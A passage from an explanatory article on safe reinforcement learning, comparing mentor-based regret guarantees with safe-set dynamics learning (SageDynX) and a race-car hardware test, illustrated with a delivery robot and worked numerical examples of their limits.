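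Reward regret is also a poor measure of safety near the end of a deployment. The robot loses 10,000 deliveries' worth of reward if it crashes fatally on the first delivery, but almost none if it does so on the last. A council should therefore look at the survival guarantee, which counts both crashes equally.

Without a mentor, an agent may still be able to abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can either commit to a risky action or abstain at no risk. Its regret can be sublinear if the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. No algorithm can achieve sublinear regret if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe place to start exploring. An agent that always commits on the first round can have infinite expected regret. As in the setting with a mentor, the regret bound gets worse exponentially with the number of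 dimensions.

### Always being able to return

Engineers can also replace the mentor with prior knowledge about the robot. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studies a machine that learns how it moves during a single unbroken run. With probability at least 1 − δ, its state must stay inside a known region and its controls within known limits at every step of the run.

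The machine starts in a known safe set, where a known controller can keep it indefinitely. A Gaussian process provides a range of plausible models of its motion. Before moving, the machine needs a plan that satisfies every constraint and ends in the safe set under all of these models. It can switch to a new plan on the way, as long as that plan also leads back to the safe set.

Suppose the delivery robot is 4 m from a wall on an unfamiliar surface, and its brakes could slow it by anything from 1.5 to 3 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, it could stop before the wall from 17.6 km/h at the highest deceleration but only from 12.5 km/h at the lowest, so its speed limit is 12.5 km/h. If it brakes while within that limit and learns that the true figure is between 2.4 and 3 m/s², it can raise the limit to 15.8 km/h without having hit the wall.

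To learn quickly, the agent chooses plans that would take it somewhere informative under at least one plausible model. It may not get there, because it doesn't yet know how it moves. But if it ends up elsewhere, it still learns that the model was wrong at some point along the way.

The algorithm, SageDynX, compares an optimistic estimate of the best reward with a pessimistic one. It stops exploring when the two are close, so it doesn't have to learn how the machine moves in places that don't matter for the task. Prajapat and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite time and that the final policy is close to the best one that safe exploration can reach. The proof relies on the following:

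- **Regularity.** Each component of the motion has a norm below a known bound.
- **Lipschitz continuity.** This applies to the motion, the reward, the policies and the model's uncertainty.
- **A safe set.** The machine starts in it, a known controller can keep it there under every plausible model, and it can move between any two states in the set within a fixed time.
- **Limited complexity.** The amount there is to learn about the motion grows slowly enough with the amount of data.
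- **Known motion in the safe set.** The reward guarantee requires an accurate model there from the start.

The machine must also observe its full state, and the random disturbances must stay below a known maximum.

This limit covers the whole deployment, not just each episode. If the true motion is among the plausible models, the machine never breaks a constraint, so δ doesn't grow with the length of the run. With δ = 0.01, the robot would meet the council's 1% limit even without a retirement date, provided breaking a constraint is the only way to cause a death.

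It can do this only because the assumptions leave no risk at any individual step. If a gust exceeded the assumed maximum once in ten million seconds on average, the robot would have an 83% chance of meeting at least one such gust in its working life. It wouldn't necessarily crash, but the proof would no longer apply. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that a strict maximum may be conservative and suggest a probabilistic version with weaker guarantees. Pedestrians are also a problem, because the region the robot has to stay inside would change as they moved.

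In the building with two doors, this robot would refuse both, because it doesn't know which one leads to the stairwell and can't plan a way back from there. It would survive but never reach the depot. More generally, a robot using this method can't discover any benefit that requires taking a step it might not be able to return from. A mentor who knows the building could tell it which door to go through.

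If small differences in the motion grow from step to step, the bound on exploration time grows exponentially with the planning horizon. The safety guarantee covers the whole run, but the reward guarantee covers only a finite horizon.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on two simulated machines, with ten random seeds each. A drone had to follow a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances, and a racing car had to follow a reference path without leaving the track. They measured how far each machine was from one whose controller knew the motion exactly. SageDynX's total error over the run was about a tenth of that of two alternatives. One learned nothing beyond its prior data. The other explored for the first 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before starting the task. These comparisons are good evidence that learning during the task saves time, but weaker evidence about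 safety, because they measure tracking error. For the car, computing each set of controls took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real use.

### A hardware test that still needs resets

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) includes a test on a real remote-controlled race car. The paper's guarantee is the episode-wise one described earlier, which limits the expected cost of every episode, with a reset between episodes.

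The algorithm draws random models of the car's motion, and a policy must meet a slightly tightened cost limit under all of them. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the truth, and the tighter limit allows for the remaining error. The policy must also visit places where the model's predictions are uncertain, unless the most rewarding policy already does so.

With four state variables and a norm bound of 3, the proof requires at least 200 million models at 95% confidence. The researchers report that far fewer were enough in practice.

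For the race car, they replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. They first trained on recorded drives, and then the car learned while driving around a stack of tyres to a goal, with a limit on the energy lost in collisions. Over three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions. The researchers note that someone has to reset the car by hand, and they leave learning without resets to future work.

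### When the mentor is wrong

The mentor guarantee doesn't protect against the mentor's own errors. If a human supervisor makes a fatal error once in ten million seconds, following them for the robot's whole working life carries an 83% risk of a death, and a robot with zero regret would have the same risk. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. This advice is sensible, but following it requires measuring the mentor's risk, which is as hard as measuring the robot's.

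A single careless answer from the mentor can also break the proof's assumption of local generalization. Suppose the mentor is distracted once and crosses at a gap of 4 seconds, but would wait at 4.1. The robot may later copy the crossing at 4.1 seconds, where it is dangerous. Under local generalization, this can't happen unless L is large. The theorem allows a mentor who is consistently somewhat reckless, but not one who is usually careful and sometimes inattentive. Real supervisors are more often the second kind, especially if they have to answer a question every ten seconds.

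The mentor also has to answer in time. In the model, the answer arrives before the robot acts, but a person may need several seconds to look at the camera image. The robot needs somewhere safe to wait, so in practice it would need both the mentor and something like the safe set of Prajapat and colleagues.

The guarantee also doesn't show that the agent will ever do better than its mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes earlier work by Kosoy (2019) in which an agent can surpass a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes picks the best one. That result requires finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the world.

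### When distance is misleading

The agent asks for help only if it recognises that a situation is unfamiliar. If a robot's camera can't distinguish a wet crossing from an icy one, the measured distance between them is close to zero and the robot won't ask. The harm from its mistake is then no longer small, because L times the measured distance doesn't account for the ice.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives a medical example in which the risk of cancer rises abruptly for spots larger than 3 mm on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would then not really be similar, and a good description would place them far apart. The agent only needs to know how far the current case is from the nearest stored one under that description, not the description itself. But the proof requires these distances to be exactly right, and the paper compares this to having a perfect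 detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

A more detailed description makes local generalization more plausible, but each dimension it adds increases the number of tests or questions, as in the covering calculation for SafeOpt. If an engineer adds road temperature, tyre grip and visibility to a description that had only the size of the gap, it goes from one dimension to four. At 1,000,000 steps, this raises the regret in the first version of the algorithm from 0.01 to 0.22.

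### How long the deployment has to be

The guarantees apply as the number of steps, T, grows without limit, but a robot operates for a finite time. With ten dimensions and 18 million steps, the regret is still about 0.45, and the robot asks for help on two-thirds of its steps. Reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10^42 steps.

These figures leave out a logarithmic factor and constants that depend on L, on the smoothness of the inputs and on the complexity of the mentor's policy. Even in one dimension with all those constants equal to 1, the logarithm raises the regret at 1,000,000 steps from 0.01 to 0.14. The regret falls below 0.01 only after about 13 billion steps, which is more than 700 times a robot's working life.

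Worst-case bounds are usually pessimistic, and the bound on regret probably is too. The bound on the number of questions is less so, because the algorithm makes its random checks at a fixed rate, however easy the environment is. Engineers could lower the rate, but the proof would then give a weaker bound.

Computation is also a problem, because the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in its list, and the bound on the list's length grows exponentially with the VC dimension. In the one-dimensional example, the bound is 410,000 policies for a VC dimension of 1 and about 10^56 for a VC dimension of 10. The researchers say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting from a set of recorded examples, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation by answering questions.

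Engineers can also reduce the number of decisions. If the robot needs help only at junctions and passes 20 on each delivery, it makes 200,000 decisions in its working life. If one number describes each junction, the robot would ask about 26,000 questions, or between two and three per delivery. One person could probably answer that many for several robots. If each junction takes ten numbers to describe, the robot would ask at 15 of the 20 junctions.
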